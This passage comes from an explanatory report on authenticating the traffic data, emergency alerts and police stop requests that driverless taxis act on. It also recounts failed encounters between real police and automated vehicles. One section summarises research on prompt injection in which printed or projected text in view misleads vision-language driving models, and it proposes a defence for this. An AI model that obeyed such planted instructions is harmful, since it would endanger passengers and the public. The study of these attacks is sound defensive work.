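In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert published a video of himself pulling a handcart with 99 second-hand phones through Berlin, which made empty streets appear red on Google Maps. According to Android Authority, each phone had its own SIM card and was using Maps for navigation. The phones would probably have passed the mast check, because they were at the locations they reported, and the Wi-Fi check too if they had encountered enough other phones. The cart had to keep moving, and the jam disappeared from the map if one vehicle drove past at normal speed. A taxi operator can therefore use its own cars to check a reported jam, because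 one of them travelling at 50 kilometres an hour is better evidence about the road than 99 slow phones belonging to strangers.

The companies' known responses were modest. Wang and colleagues reported their findings to Google, which owns Waze. In April 2016, a new version of Waze stopped sending positions when the user wasn't driving and began hiding the start and end of each trip. This made users harder to track, but the researchers warned that simulated devices were still a problem. New accounts also had to be verified by text message, but an attacker could avoid this by using an older version of the app's interface. Eastern Mirror's *Virtual traffic jams* reports that, after Weckert's video, Google admitted it had not fully worked out how to handle travel by wagon and hinted that such cases might help it improve its maps.

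### False closures without a known attacker

Recent cases have involved closures more often than jams, and nobody has shown that any of them was an attack. On 29 May 2025, a public holiday, Google Maps wrongly showed motorways across Germany as closed, including many near Berlin, Düsseldorf and Dortmund. Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country* (2025) reports that the error lasted a few hours and that its cause was unclear. Google said only that its data came from outside companies, public sources and users.

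In March 2026 the app wrongly showed part of the A3 motorway near Wiesbaden as closed for more than half a day. The City of Wiesbaden's *False Report Circulated for Hours* describes heavy traffic in the city as drivers left the motorway. The head of the city's transport department demanded that such errors be corrected within minutes. In Scotland that September, a false report that the A9 was closed sent drivers onto a single-lane, two-way road. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) reports that some had to reverse to get out.

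An operator that authenticated its connection to the map company would still have received all these false closures. A fleet that rerouted around them would also have added to the jams on the detours.

### Does each message need its own signature?

Some industry experts consider secure connections sufficient between servers. 5GAA's *V2N2X security, privacy, and data quality* (2025), a position paper updated in August 2026, argues this in detail. It proposes a network of sharing servers through which road authorities, carmakers and service providers exchange data. Before joining, each member agrees to a code of conduct and receives a certificate. Whenever two servers connect, they check each other's certificates (mutual authentication) and encrypt everything they exchange, usually using TLS, the protocol that also protects websites.

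The paper mainly argues that "everyone involved knows the other party it is communicating with". Unlike a car that receives radio messages from strangers, a map company may have only a few dozen partners, all under contract. If one of them sends bad data, the company knows whom to hold responsible. The sharing servers would also look for odd values, quarantine suspicious messages and disconnect members whose data is poor. 5GAA concludes that signing each message would add processing and complexity for no benefit.

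This works well for honest mistakes and for attackers outside the network, but much less well if someone breaks into one of the servers in the middle. TLS protects data between two servers, but each server decrypts what it receives. Suppose an intruder at the data exchange edits the county's closure notice to list a busy motorway instead of the cracked bridge. The exchange still has its genuine certificate, so the map company and everyone after it accept the notice. Traffic diverted from the motorway fills the detours, and the taxi drives over the cracked bridge.

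If the county had signed the notice, the map company could check the signature and discover the change at once. Without a signature, somebody would have to notice the problem and compare the servers' logs. An intruder may have altered the exchange's log too. The contract would help settle who pays for the damage only after it had happened.

An intruder could also delete the notice, leaving the receiver with no signature to check. The county can make such deletions detectable by signing a complete, numbered list of its current closures every minute. If list 814 arrives right after list 812, or the next list doesn't arrive on time, the receiver can detect that a list is missing.

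An annex to the 5GAA paper allows members to attach an original signed message and its certificate when they use the network to carry messages between radio stations. The annex does not require anyone inside the network to verify the signature if the message came from a trusted member. An operator at the end of the chain can still verify the signature and should do so.

Verifying signatures on closures would take little processing. If 500 agencies each signed a list every minute, a receiver would have to verify about eight signatures a second. The Raspberry Pi in the earlier estimate could verify about 100, including the certificates. 5GAA's concern about overhead is more reasonable for signal timing, because a server receiving ten messages a second from each of 5,000 junctions would have to verify 50,000 signatures a second.

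Administration would take more work, because all 500 agencies would have to protect their keys and renew their certificates, and somebody would have to maintain a list of which roads each agency may close. The signature also no longer matches when the exchange rewrites the county's record in another format, so the exchange has to pass on the original as well and the receiver has to compare the two. When a map company infers a jam from thousands of phones, the report has no single author, and only the map company could sign it.

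On balance, agencies should sign their closures and reopenings, and receivers should continue to accept unsigned closures as weaker evidence. Rerouting one taxi requires only a 9% probability that the report is genuine, according to the earlier table of thresholds, and a closure from an authenticated exchange should usually be more likely than that to be genuine. Discarding such a closure because a small county forgot to renew its certificate would do more harm than an occasional needless detour. A signature matters much more if the closure would divert a whole fleet, or if the message would send cars back onto a closed road.

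Secure connections also don't help if the data was false when it entered the network. Wang and colleagues tested four other apps, including Uber and Tinder, and found that all four used TLS encryption but still accepted false positions from a script. 5GAA's members would be identified companies, but some of their data would come from unidentified users like those of these apps. The paper suggests that members compare data from several users before sharing it.

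### Alerts from emergency vehicles

Commercial feeds can also warn a vehicle that a fire engine or police car is nearby. The largest examples come from Safety Cloud, a service from the American company HAAS Alert that sends alerts over mobile networks. Axios' *Digital emergency alerts could help reroute robotaxis* (2026) reports that more than 5,000 agencies have installed it on emergency vehicles, tow trucks, school buses and snow ploughs. The alerts appear on the screens of nearly 3 million cars, and tens of millions of other drivers receive them through Waze and Apple Maps. S&P Global's *ŠKODA expands Traffication system with HAAS Alert to more European countries* reports that the service was active in 13 European countries.

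So far the alerts are mainly for human drivers. Kodiak, which makes driving systems for automated trucks, uses Safety Cloud to warn other drivers when one of its trucks has stopped on the shoulder. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that Kodiak may later receive alerts too and use them in its trucks' decisions.

The main benefit for a robotaxi would be earlier warning. An alert could reach the taxi while the fire engine was still several streets away, before the taxi's microphones could detect the siren, giving the operator time to choose another street. But the operator would have to rely on HAAS Alert to have checked that the alert came from a real fire engine. HAAS Alert obtained two security certifications for 2024, SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. These involve audits of how a company protects its systems and data, which is useful evidence about the server's security but doesn't show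 that any particular alert is genuine. Someone who stole a tow truck with the equipment on board might still be able to send false alerts.

An operator can limit the harm by having the taxi use alerts only to slow down, leave room or change routes. As with V2X radios, a missing alert doesn't mean that no emergency vehicle is nearby, because many of the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States have not joined. The taxi should still respond to a siren when the feed shows no alert.

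### A working procedure

The operator's servers should do most of the checking, because they can compare sources. They start by authenticating every connection in both directions and accepting data only from a list of known servers. If a certificate check fails, the operator should keep the last good data for a while and mark it as ageing. It should not switch to an unauthenticated copy of the feed, because that would give an attacker a reason to make the check fail.

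The operator should next record where each closure came from, including the author's name, the servers that handled it, the time at each server, and the original signed record if there is one. Since some of these fields are optional in feeds such as Ohio's, the operator may have to require them in its contracts. If an exchange reports a break-in, staff can use these records to find every closure that passed through it and check those first.

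The operator should then give each report its own expiry time instead of relying on the provider to delete it. Google Maps normally removes incident reports that nobody confirms, but *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) describes a fault that left them on the map for hours or even days. An unconfirmed report from a driver might expire after 30 minutes, while a closure from a road authority can last until its stated end, as long as the authority's feed still lists it. If a feed that normally updates every minute has not updated for ten, the operator should treat it as broken and keep the existing closures. When a closure expires, the road's status is unknown, and it may still be closed.

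Before diverting many cars, the operator should look for a second source. Government Technology's *Why did Google Maps falsely say most of the German autobahns were* notes that German drivers could have discovered the 2025 error by checking Apple Maps or Waze. Checking another map is sensible, but two maps can share a source. Wang and colleagues found in experiments that false accidents and roadworks reported in Waze appeared on Google Maps about two minutes later without any verification. The Esri programme also sends the same closure to both apps, so a county's typing error could appear in both. The record of origin lets the operator see whether two reports have the same origin. The best second sources are the road authority's own feed, a telephone call to its control room, and the operator's cars on nearby roads.

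Finally, the taxi compares the feed with what its sensors detect. For congestion, the sensors can simply overrule the feed, because a taxi that is moving freely is not in a jam. Closures need more care:

| Feed | What the sensors detect | What the taxi does |
|---|---|---|
| Road open | Cones, barriers or an officer blocking the way | Stays out and reports the closure to the operator |
| Road closed | Barriers | Stays out |
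| Road closed | An empty road with no barriers | Stays out while the operator checks |
| Road closed | Ordinary traffic using the road | Stays out while the operator checks, which should now be quick |

The sensors can always make the taxi more careful, but they can't cancel a closure by themselves. A camera can't detect a crack under a bridge, and the county's crew may not have arrived with the barriers yet. Other drivers may be crossing only because they haven't heard about the closure. If the closure turns out to be false, as on the A9, the taxi has lost a few minutes.

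A false reopening is more dangerous. An intruder who marks the cracked bridge as open at midnight could send every taxi in the area across it, and their sensors might not detect the damage. The operator should therefore accept an early reopening only if the county has signed it or its control room has confirmed it.

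## Recognising a police stop at the roadside

A closure notice from a server comes with at least one certificate that the operator can check, but a police car behind a taxi usually provides none. The ADS therefore has to judge the stop from light, sound, appearance and movement, all of which an impostor can copy.

In the earlier example, a car with flashing red and blue lights came up behind a driverless taxi at night. The table lists what the taxi's sensors could detect about that car and anyone who got out of it.

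| What the taxi can detect | What it suggests | What an impostor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and flash pattern of the lights | An emergency vehicle | A light bar from an online shop |
| Siren | An emergency vehicle, possibly out of sight | A loudspeaker and a recording |
| Markings | The police force that owns the car | Paint, stickers or a stolen police car |
| Position behind the taxi, at the same speed | The signal may be meant for the taxi | Any car |
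| Uniform | The person is an officer | A costume |
| Gesture or shouted order | What the person wants the taxi to do | Nothing |

Emergency lights are easy to get. For an experiment on car cameras reported in *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) bought red and blue emergency lights on AliExpress and fitted them to a white Honda Civic.

A digital signature is hard to forge because the signer holds a secret. Police signals can't contain a secret because every driver has to recognise them, including a tourist who has never seen that force's cars before, so a forger can study them too. Some police cars may carry a radio whose certificate identifies the car as an emergency vehicle, but the taxi can't count on one at most roadside stops.

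The signals are still useful evidence, because copying the lights, siren, markings and uniform together costs more than putting one lamp on a dashboard and carries a greater risk of arrest. But the taxi shouldn't count them as independent confirmations, since one person can buy them all. It also can't require every signal, because it would then ignore many genuine officers, such as those in unmarked cars and detectives, who don't wear uniforms.

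### What a human driver does when in doubt

Human drivers have the same problem with unmarked cars. They can't resolve it by looking more closely, so they delay and try to find someone else to ask.

| Human driver's option | What an automated vehicle can do |
|---|---|
| Slow down and switch on the hazard lights, to show the officer that they have noticed | The same, immediately |
| Drive on slowly to a busy, well-lit place | The same, if its map includes suitable places, but an officer may think the car has failed to notice the stop |
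| Phone the police and ask whether the stop is real | Alert the operator's staff, who can phone |
| Keep the doors locked and ask for identification through the window | Keep the doors locked and film the card, though a camera image won't expose a good fake |
| Ask for a marked car or a uniformed officer | Let staff ask through a loudspeaker |

Phoning is the most useful option because it brings in a source that the impostor doesn't control. A human driver can also question the officer and judge the answer, which an ADS can do only with help from staff. The automated vehicle has one advantage, though, because it can film the whole encounter from several sides and send the pictures to someone away from the scene, who can assess them more calmly than a frightened driver could.

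### From a flashing light to a parked car

An ADS has to detect the emergency vehicle, work out whether the signal is meant for it, interpret any gestures, and choose a place to stop. An error in any of these steps can make its response wrong.

Detection works best with both sight and sound. *Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation* (2026) notes that microphones fail in noisy streets, while cameras fail at night or when something hides the emergency vehicle. Its model, AVNet, can use sound, video or both. If a camera misses 10% of emergency vehicles and a microphone misses 20%, both will miss the same vehicle only 2% of the time, provided the misses are unrelated. The true figure would be higher, because a lorry directly behind the taxi might hide the lights and muffle the siren at once. AVNet's training data comes from AudioSet,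 a collection of clips from online videos, so a buyer would need separate tests with microphones mounted on a moving car.

Sound has had less attention than sight. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) says that hidden sirens and shouted warnings are largely absent from perception systems that learn from driving data. Companies have nevertheless worked on recognising sirens for years. In the summer of 2017, Waymo invited police and fire crews in Chandler, Arizona, to approach its minivans from all angles on a closed course with their lights and sirens on, according to Transport Topics' *First Responders Work With Developers to ‘Teach’ Self-Driving Cars to Pull Over*.

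The cameras must cover the road behind as well as ahead. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) describes a system that detects blue lights, the usual colour in Europe, all around the vehicle. An American version would also have to detect red ones.

Once the ADS has detected a police car, it has to work out whether the officer wants to stop the taxi or just get past. Ford's engineers asked Ken Monroe, a Michigan state trooper, about this when they rode with him in the summer of 2018. He told Transport Topics that the best cue they had found was how long the police car stayed behind the automated vehicle.

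A made-up example shows how quickly this cue becomes informative. Suppose 400 emergency vehicles come up behind the taxi, 380 to pass it and 20 to stop it. The taxi slows and moves to the right. Ten seconds later, 38 of the 380 and 19 of the 20 are still behind it. The probability that a vehicle still behind the taxi is there to stop it has risen from 5% to 33%. If only four of the 38 but all of the 19 remain after another ten seconds, the probability is 83%.

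The taxi should start pulling over at once rather than drive on for 20 seconds to find out whether it is being stopped, because moving over and stopping is usually also the right response to an emergency vehicle that needs to pass. It can gather the rest of the evidence at the kerb. The taxi can leave if the police car drives past, but has to stay if the police car parks behind it.

Police officers' gestures are harder for automated vehicles to recognise. Zachary Doerzaph of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute told Transport Topics that teaching cars to pull to the right is relatively straightforward, but that officers on foot are a much greater challenge. Human drivers also use eye contact or a nod to show an officer that they have understood an order.

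The best recent figures come from China, where traffic police use a standard set of arm signals. *RSC-GestureNet* (2026) tracks an officer's body in video and allows for unreliable tracking points. It uses only frames that a car would already have received, and it was right 93.3% of the time. Its F1 score, averaged equally across gestures, was 0.917, which suggests that it recognised rarer gestures slightly less well. Two earlier systems for the same task scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower. On real roads, however, automated vehicles have failed to comply with police gestures, and Tandon and colleagues conclude that these vehicles still struggle to recognise human authority.

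Accuracy may be lower for ordinary people on real streets. *Gesture Matters* (Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat, 2026) classified pedestrians' gestures in real video as "stop", "go", "thanks or greeting" or no gesture, and got 87% right. Reading a trained officer's signals is a different task, so the gap of six percentage points doesn't measure the effect of real streets alone.

Police-gesture systems are also built on little data. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) found only one public dataset of traffic police gestures. It has 21 videos, some filmed indoors, of people imitating eight Chinese signals. Its labels start late, which can teach a system to respond late. A buyer should ask how many officers appear in a supplier's data, and whether the supplier tested the system on officers who were not in the training data.

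An overall accuracy figure also combines two errors with different consequences. A taxi that mistakes "go" for "stop" holds up traffic, but one that mistakes "stop" for "go" may drive into crossing cars, so a supplier should report the second error separately.

These accuracy figures don't measure whether a vehicle can tell if the person waving is a police officer. Waymo's spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the company's cars could distinguish police from civilians standing in the road. Company footage from Tempe, Arizona, in January 2019 shows a Waymo minivan waiting at a junction with dead traffic lights, then driving on when an officer waved it through. That is a good result, but the minivan might have responded the same way to a person in a costume.

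As with unsigned messages, a gesture that makes the taxi more careful needs little proof, so the taxi should slow down or stop for almost anyone who holds up a hand in the road. It should obey a wave through a red light only if it has good evidence that the person waving is an officer and its own sensors show that the junction is clear.

Finally, the taxi has to find a place to stop. Under Waymo's 2018 protocol for police, a car with police lights flashing behind it should pull over when it finds a safe place. At 50 kilometres an hour, a taxi braking gently at 2 metres per second squared needs about 48 metres to stop, so it has to skip any closer gap or brake harder. It should stop outside the traffic lanes and leave the officer room to walk. It should not move to a better place once the officer has left the patrol car.

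### Encounters with real police

A Cruise robotaxi broke that last rule in San Francisco on 2 April 2022. Police had pulled over the driverless Chevrolet Bolt, apparently because its headlights were off. The Autopian describes a bystander's video in which an officer tries the door handle and starts back towards the patrol car, and the Bolt drives off. It crosses the junction, switches on its hazard lights and stops about 80 feet (24 metres) from its first stop, still in a traffic lane.

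Cruise said the car had been heading for the nearest safe place to stop. *Autonomous vehicle developers provide a look at law enforcement interaction* (Quimby, 2022) reports that the company also told KTVU, a local television station, that after the car pulled away, its staff took control and stopped it at the side of the street. Both statements could be true if the ADS began the move and staff ended it. Nearly eight months later, Quimby still found it unclear why the car had left.

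If Cruise's explanation is right, the ADS applied a sensible rule at the wrong moment. It may have had no way to represent that a traffic stop was already under way. A designer can add a "held by police" state that keeps the car still until an officer releases it, with exceptions for dangers such as a fire.

The officers also had no way of knowing whether the car would stay. Embark, an automated-truck company, addressed this in a demonstration with police in Texas in August 2022. After its truck pulled over on a public highway, a display on the side showed that it was safe to approach, and a deputy found the truck's documents in an outside lockbox.

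The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tried a similar idea in October 2023. Its automated Ford F-150 pickup went through 18 situations on the Interstate 395 express lanes in Arlington, Virginia (Virginia Tech, 2023, *Autonomous driving tested with real-world scenarios*). In one, the truck pulled over for a simulated stop by a state trooper (Roads & Bridges, *Autonomous Vehicle Gets Tested to Improve Road Safety*). A touch screen on the passenger window let an officer view the registration or talk to a fleet manager (Grimes, 2023, *Virginia Tech Researchers Test Autonomous Vehicle Traffic Stops*). Other scenarios included hand signals from an "authority the vehicle recognizes".

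The trials showed that a traffic stop without a driver can work when everyone cooperates. They were demonstrations with partners who had helped plan the scenarios, and Virginia Tech's account gives no failure rates. The trials also did not solve the problem of impostors. Mike Mollenhauer, a division director at the institute, said his team was still trying to work out how the vehicle would identify who is an authority and how much control that person should have.

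The Waymo taxi that tried to pass a California Highway Patrol traffic break on 6 November 2026 faced a signal that was harder to recognise. Officers were holding back all traffic on Interstate 280, so no police car was behind the taxi with a signal meant for it alone. They conveyed the order mainly by how they positioned their patrol cars across the lanes. Potter reports that one of the cars swerved to close the gap the taxi was heading for. The Highway Patrol said it had not contacted Waymo before or after the incident, so the taxi had no police message to compare with what its sensors detected.

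Accounts of the incident differ. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, describes the taxi speeding past other traffic, coming dangerously close to a patrol car and using its turn signal. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, dates the incident to the following week, perhaps because the video spread then. He also asks whether a Waymo recognises police only when their lights are flashing.

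The video doesn't show how the ADS interpreted the patrol cars. The ADS may have classified them as slow traffic to overtake, or identified them as police but misjudged what the officers wanted. Engineers would fix the first problem with better detection and the second with a rule against passing police cars that are holding back traffic.

The incident was a secondary reason for California's freeway ban. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the ban followed repeated incursions into construction zones and that the traffic break "also contributed", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to emergency vehicles and construction zones, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

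Two other encounters involve a moving police car. In November 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot drove along a Californian freeway at 70 miles an hour with its driver slumped at the wheel. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, not an ADS, and it didn't respond to the lights and siren behind it. One patrol car held back the traffic while another pulled in front of the Tesla and slowed until both had stopped. The second encounter involved the Waymo that a highway patrol car chased through a construction zone in May 2026. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), the passenger said the Waymo eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

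| Encounter | Result | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla on Autopilot, November 2018 | Drove on until police boxed it in | Response to lights and siren |
| Waymo in Tempe, January 2019 | Obeyed an officer's wave | Nothing |
| Cruise in San Francisco, April 2022 | Stopped, then moved across a junction | Choosing a stopping place and staying there |
| Virginia Tech, October 2023 | Pulled over in a staged stop | Nothing reported |
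| Waymo on Highway 101, May 2026 | Drove on while someone shouted "Stop Waymo" | Recognising or obeying the order |
| Waymo on Interstate 280, November 2026 | Tried to pass a traffic break | Recognising the police or their order |

The police were genuine in all six cases, and there is no sign that any vehicle disobeyed because its software treated them as possible impostors. In four cases the vehicle failed to recognise or obey the police, and stricter authentication would not have prevented any of these failures. Authenticity came up only in a question from Mollenhauer, which went unanswered.

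This evidence favours making vehicles quicker to respond to anything that resembles police. But this change would also help impostors, so a company that makes it should test its vehicles with both real and fake police. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for generating and evaluating encounters between driving systems and emergency vehicles. Testers could build on such work by adding vehicles that only imitate emergency vehicles.

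### Lights, images and words that deceive cameras

An impostor tries to make the ADS detect a police officer who isn't there. Researchers have found that flashing lights can also make a camera system fail to detect a vehicle.

After 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles, Feldman and colleagues tested how emergency lights affect object detection. They parked a Honda Civic in front of a Tesla Model 3 and recorded it with the Tesla's front camera for 30 seconds, with the Civic's emergency lights off for the first half and on for the second. They ran four widely used object detectors on the video. A detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a driving system typically ignores objects that score below some threshold.

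The detectors' confidence that the Honda was a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off, but with them on it fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4 in at least three of the four detectors. In one pair of images, confidence dropped from 0.98 to 0.03. The glare changed with each flash, and the effect was strongest in the dark. Software that follows objects from one frame to the next didn't solve the problem.

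These results don't explain the Tesla crashes. The researchers had no access to Tesla's detection software, and they note that investigators had already named driver distraction as a primary cause. The experiment also used only cameras. Radar and laser scanners don't depend on visible light, so a robotaxi that carries them has another way to detect the parked car. Still, the lights meant to make a police car conspicuous can make it harder for some software to detect, and an attacker could exploit that.

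Existing methods for removing glare improved the pictures but did little for detection, and they were too slow for driving. Feldman and colleagues built a defence called Caracetamol, which removes the glare with one model and passes the result to a detector retrained on emergency vehicles. It also keeps every detection from the original system, so no car that the original found is lost. With two of the detectors, it raised the average confidence by 0.20 and the lower bound by 0.33, while processing 30 to 50 frames a second. When the researchers reported the problem, NHTSA replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights. Tesla said that its reward programme for reporting security flaws did not cover adversarial changes to the environment.

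False images can also give a vehicle false instructions. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which a vehicle's camera system recognised projected traffic signs as real. A map of known signs is a good defence against a fake speed limit, but it helps less with police signs and roadblocks, which are usually temporary.

Newer driving systems may use vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words. They can read an unfamiliar sign that an ordinary detector would miss, but they may also follow words an attacker has put in view. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed deceptive instructions in the images given to such models. They tested the attack on a driving system, two drone tasks and a real robotic vehicle, and it consistently did better than earlier attacks.

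The success rates can be high at short range. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), printed text changed the models' answers or actions in more than 80% of physical tests. Over distances of one to five metres, success fell as the text appeared smaller. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models for wearable devices and found that distance mattered most among the physical factors it varied. A taxi in traffic usually has to read signs from much further away, so these rates don't apply directly. An attacker would need larger text, which other people are more likely to notice. However, a taxi waiting at a junction may be only a few metres from someone holding a sign.

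The taxi can't ignore all text, because road crews put out written signs and police cars in some countries, including Germany, show orders such as "please follow" on a lit display. A safer design lets the model read signs but not act on them. Other software then matches the model's output to a short list of permitted meanings, such as "road closed" or "stop", and discards everything else. A printed order to stop can make the taxi slow down and check for police, but an order to speed up, unlock the doors or ignore a pedestrian should have no effect, however official it looks.

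This design doesn't block a false sign that uses a permitted meaning, such as a forged "road closed" sign, but it does limit the harm to a needless stop or detour. A tester can measure the remaining risk by placing harmless false signs at realistic distances on a closed course and counting how often the signs change the vehicle's planned route or speed.

### Has anyone posed as police to stop one?

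As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of anyone impersonating police to stop an automated vehicle. None of the 11 incidents that Tandon and colleagues list involves an impostor. The nearest parallels are a man in Denver who traps Waymos with traffic cones and a fake officer who pulled over a Tesla.

That is some reassurance, since Waymo alone now provides more than half a million trips a week. But a robotaxi already stops for a person or car in its way, so someone who only wants to annoy the company doesn't need to impersonate the police. Police lights are more useful to a criminal who wants the doors open, or wants the car to stop in a quiet street instead of at a busy junction. An automated truck with valuable cargo and nobody on board might be a more tempting target than a taxi.

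Some cases may also have gone unnoticed. If a car with flashing lights pulled a taxi over and then left, the operator might record it as an ordinary police stop. Operators could check by asking the police after each stop whether one of their officers had made it. Designers could then use the measured share of genuine stops, instead of a guess, when they set the threshold for pulling over.

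## Confirming a request through the operator and the police

An operator that doubts a police stop request can check it with the police while the car is still at the kerb. The officer or the vehicle contacts the remote operations centre, and the centre's staff then contact the police over a separate line.

### The call-back, step by step

In the earlier example, a caller gave a name and badge number and asked staff to keep a driverless taxi where it was, saying its passenger was a suspect. Holding a stopped car in place does little harm, so staff can agree to that at once and verify the caller before they unlock the doors or give up control.

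The operator's staff first identify the vehicle by comparing the number plate and location given by the caller with the fleet's position data. Anyone on the pavement can read a plate, so a match shows only that the caller is referring to a real taxi. A request through the taxi's own microphone is slightly better evidence, because the person making it has to be at the car.

Staff then look through the taxi's cameras. If the caller claims to be standing beside the taxi but the street is empty, he is lying or has the wrong car. If staff see a patrol car, they note its number. They also ask for the officer's agency and the incident number, which a police dispatch centre assigns to each event. A dispatcher can look up the incident number in seconds to check that the caller didn't make it up.

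Calling the agency back provides most of the proof that a request is genuine. Staff phone the agency's dispatch centre and ask whether the incident exists, who is assigned to it and what that officer wants. They must use a number from the operator's own directory, not one the caller offers, because an accomplice could answer it. Dialling 911 is a poor substitute because it usually connects staff with dispatchers near their own building, who may be hundreds of miles from the taxi. The operator therefore has to collect and test a direct number for every agency in its service area in advance.

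In the earlier calculation, a convincing badge number raised the probability that an order was genuine from 10% to 18%. Suppose dispatchers confirm 95% of genuine requests and mistakenly confirm 1% of false ones. A confirmation then raises the probability from 10% to 91%, which is above the 75% needed to unlock the doors but below the 98% needed to halt the fleet.

Confirming that an incident is real doesn't prove that the person at the car is the officer assigned to it. An impostor could hear about an incident on an unencrypted police channel and quote it. For risky requests, staff could give the dispatcher a random word to send to the officer's patrol-car computer, and the officer would say it into the taxi's microphone. A real stop may also be missing from the dispatcher's records because the officer has only just stopped the car and hasn't reported it yet. This is common enough to plan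 for, so a dispatcher who finds no record should radio the officer before anyone concludes that the request is fake.

Staff then authorise the narrowest action that meets the request. They log who made the request, who confirmed it, what the cameras showed, what the car did and when the authorisation ends.

### What the published plans contain

Operators publish guides for police and firefighters on how to deal with their automated vehicles. The table compares the steps above with Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) and Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025).

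| Step | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the vehicle | Vehicle number, plate and location | Plate or chassis number, and location |
| View the cameras | Not described | An officer who wants to drive the car shows a badge to a camera on its side |
| Identify the officer | Name and agency | Name, agency and badge number |
| Ask for an incident number | No | No |
| Call back through dispatch | Not described | Not described |
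| Authorise | Staff release the car for manual driving | Staff grant access to the controls |
| Log | Not described | The car saves recordings and logs an incident |

Operators may have checks they keep private, which would be sensible because an impostor can also read the guides. But a call-back needs police cooperation, so at least the dispatchers would have to know about it.

Tesla also asks anyone who wants an area closed to leave a phone number, but calling it would only reach the same person. In its guide, Waymo tells police to send a warrant, subpoena or similar document if they want data from a car. Police who want to drive the car provide "identification verification information, if requested".

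Some cars respond automatically to a police stop before anyone has checked that it is genuine. When a Tesla robotaxi pulls over for police, it rolls down its front windows and connects the cabin to staff, and if nobody is inside, it unlocks the passenger doors. An open window lets an impostor reach a passenger before staff have spoken to anyone. A speaker on the outside of the car would avoid this, and Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) describes one built into the doors. According to Waymo's guide, staff can unlock the doors and lower the windows, but Hoodline's *Atlanta Cops Get Six Page Playbook for Reining In Waymo Robotaxis* (2026) reports that an Atlanta police order describes the cars as doing both automatically. The guide and the order should agree, because police who expect a door to open may break the window if it stays locked.

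The COPS Office summary of the US Justice Department's 2025 white paper advises officers to learn how to recognise an automated vehicle, signal it to stop, make sure it stays still and find out who owns it, but doesn't mention the operator checking that the officer is genuine. According to US DOT's *Report identifies 17 major challenges facing law enforcement interactions with automated vehicles*, participants in a July 2019 workshop for the Justice Department's research arm warned that stops using only lights or sound left vehicles vulnerable to unauthorised people. They proposed a system for authenticated agencies and wanted officers always to be able to reach a responsible human.

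Officers have practical objections to more steps. PERF, an association of police leaders, reports that officers can't be expected to know several companies' procedures in detail. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, says that requiring officers at a dangerous stop to first get assurances from remote staff is an unreasonable burden. The operator and the dispatcher should therefore handle the call-back, with the officer doing little more than giving an incident number. A single procedure shared by all companies would help more than improving each company's separate procedure.

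Police also need a way to verify that a call comes from the operator. In September 2026, Police1's *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders carrying ghost gun* (2026) reported that San Francisco police detained two riders after a call from Waymo and found a rifle in the car. Someone imitating Waymo's staff on the phone could send armed officers to an innocent passenger. The dispatcher can prevent this in the same way, by phoning the operator on a stored number.

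### California's deadlines

California has the most detailed rules on these contacts. Section 38751 of its Vehicle Code, reproduced by FindLaw, took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to vehicles with no human operator on board.

| What the operator must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Answer a dedicated emergency telephone line | 30 seconds |
| Connect an official at the car to a person through the car's voice device | 30 seconds after the request |
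| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area after an emergency message | Two minutes after receiving it |
| Give an agency what it needs to start sending such messages | 30 business days after the agency gives notice |

The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs. Heavy trucks are exempt from the voice device but not from the telephone line or the area messages. The two-minute limit applies to the operator's order to its fleet, and the cars may take longer to leave.

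California DMV's *Order to Adopt* repeats the deadlines for light vehicles in the state's deployment rules. The department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the rules on 28 April 2026 and warned that a company whose cars enter a closed area may have its permit restricted or suspended.

Neither the statute nor the deployment rules explain how an operator should authenticate a caller or an area message. The statute allows messages by "commonly available communication methods", which seems to include ordinary phone calls and emails. It lets dispatchers, police and other first responders send them, and its list of eligible officials is open-ended. The closest the deployment rules come is requiring companies to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defending against cyber-attacks and "false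 vehicle control commands". A company could meet that requirement by strongly encrypting communications between its servers and its cars, but still act on a phone call from an impostor.

SFMTA (2025) found other gaps in a draft of the rules. The draft didn't require companies to submit data showing that they answered within 30 seconds. It also required backup communications for the links to the car and its passengers, but not for the officers' link. In the adopted deployment rules, companies certify that they meet the 30-second deadline, but the officers' link still has no backup requirement of its own.

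The agency did get one change that also improves security. Under the draft, an area would have stayed closed until the agency that closed it cleared it. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department revised this to match the statute, so a closure now ends after the time the official sets, unless an official extends it. A forged closure that nobody notices will therefore expire, although the forger can choose a long duration.

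### Genuine accounts, false requests

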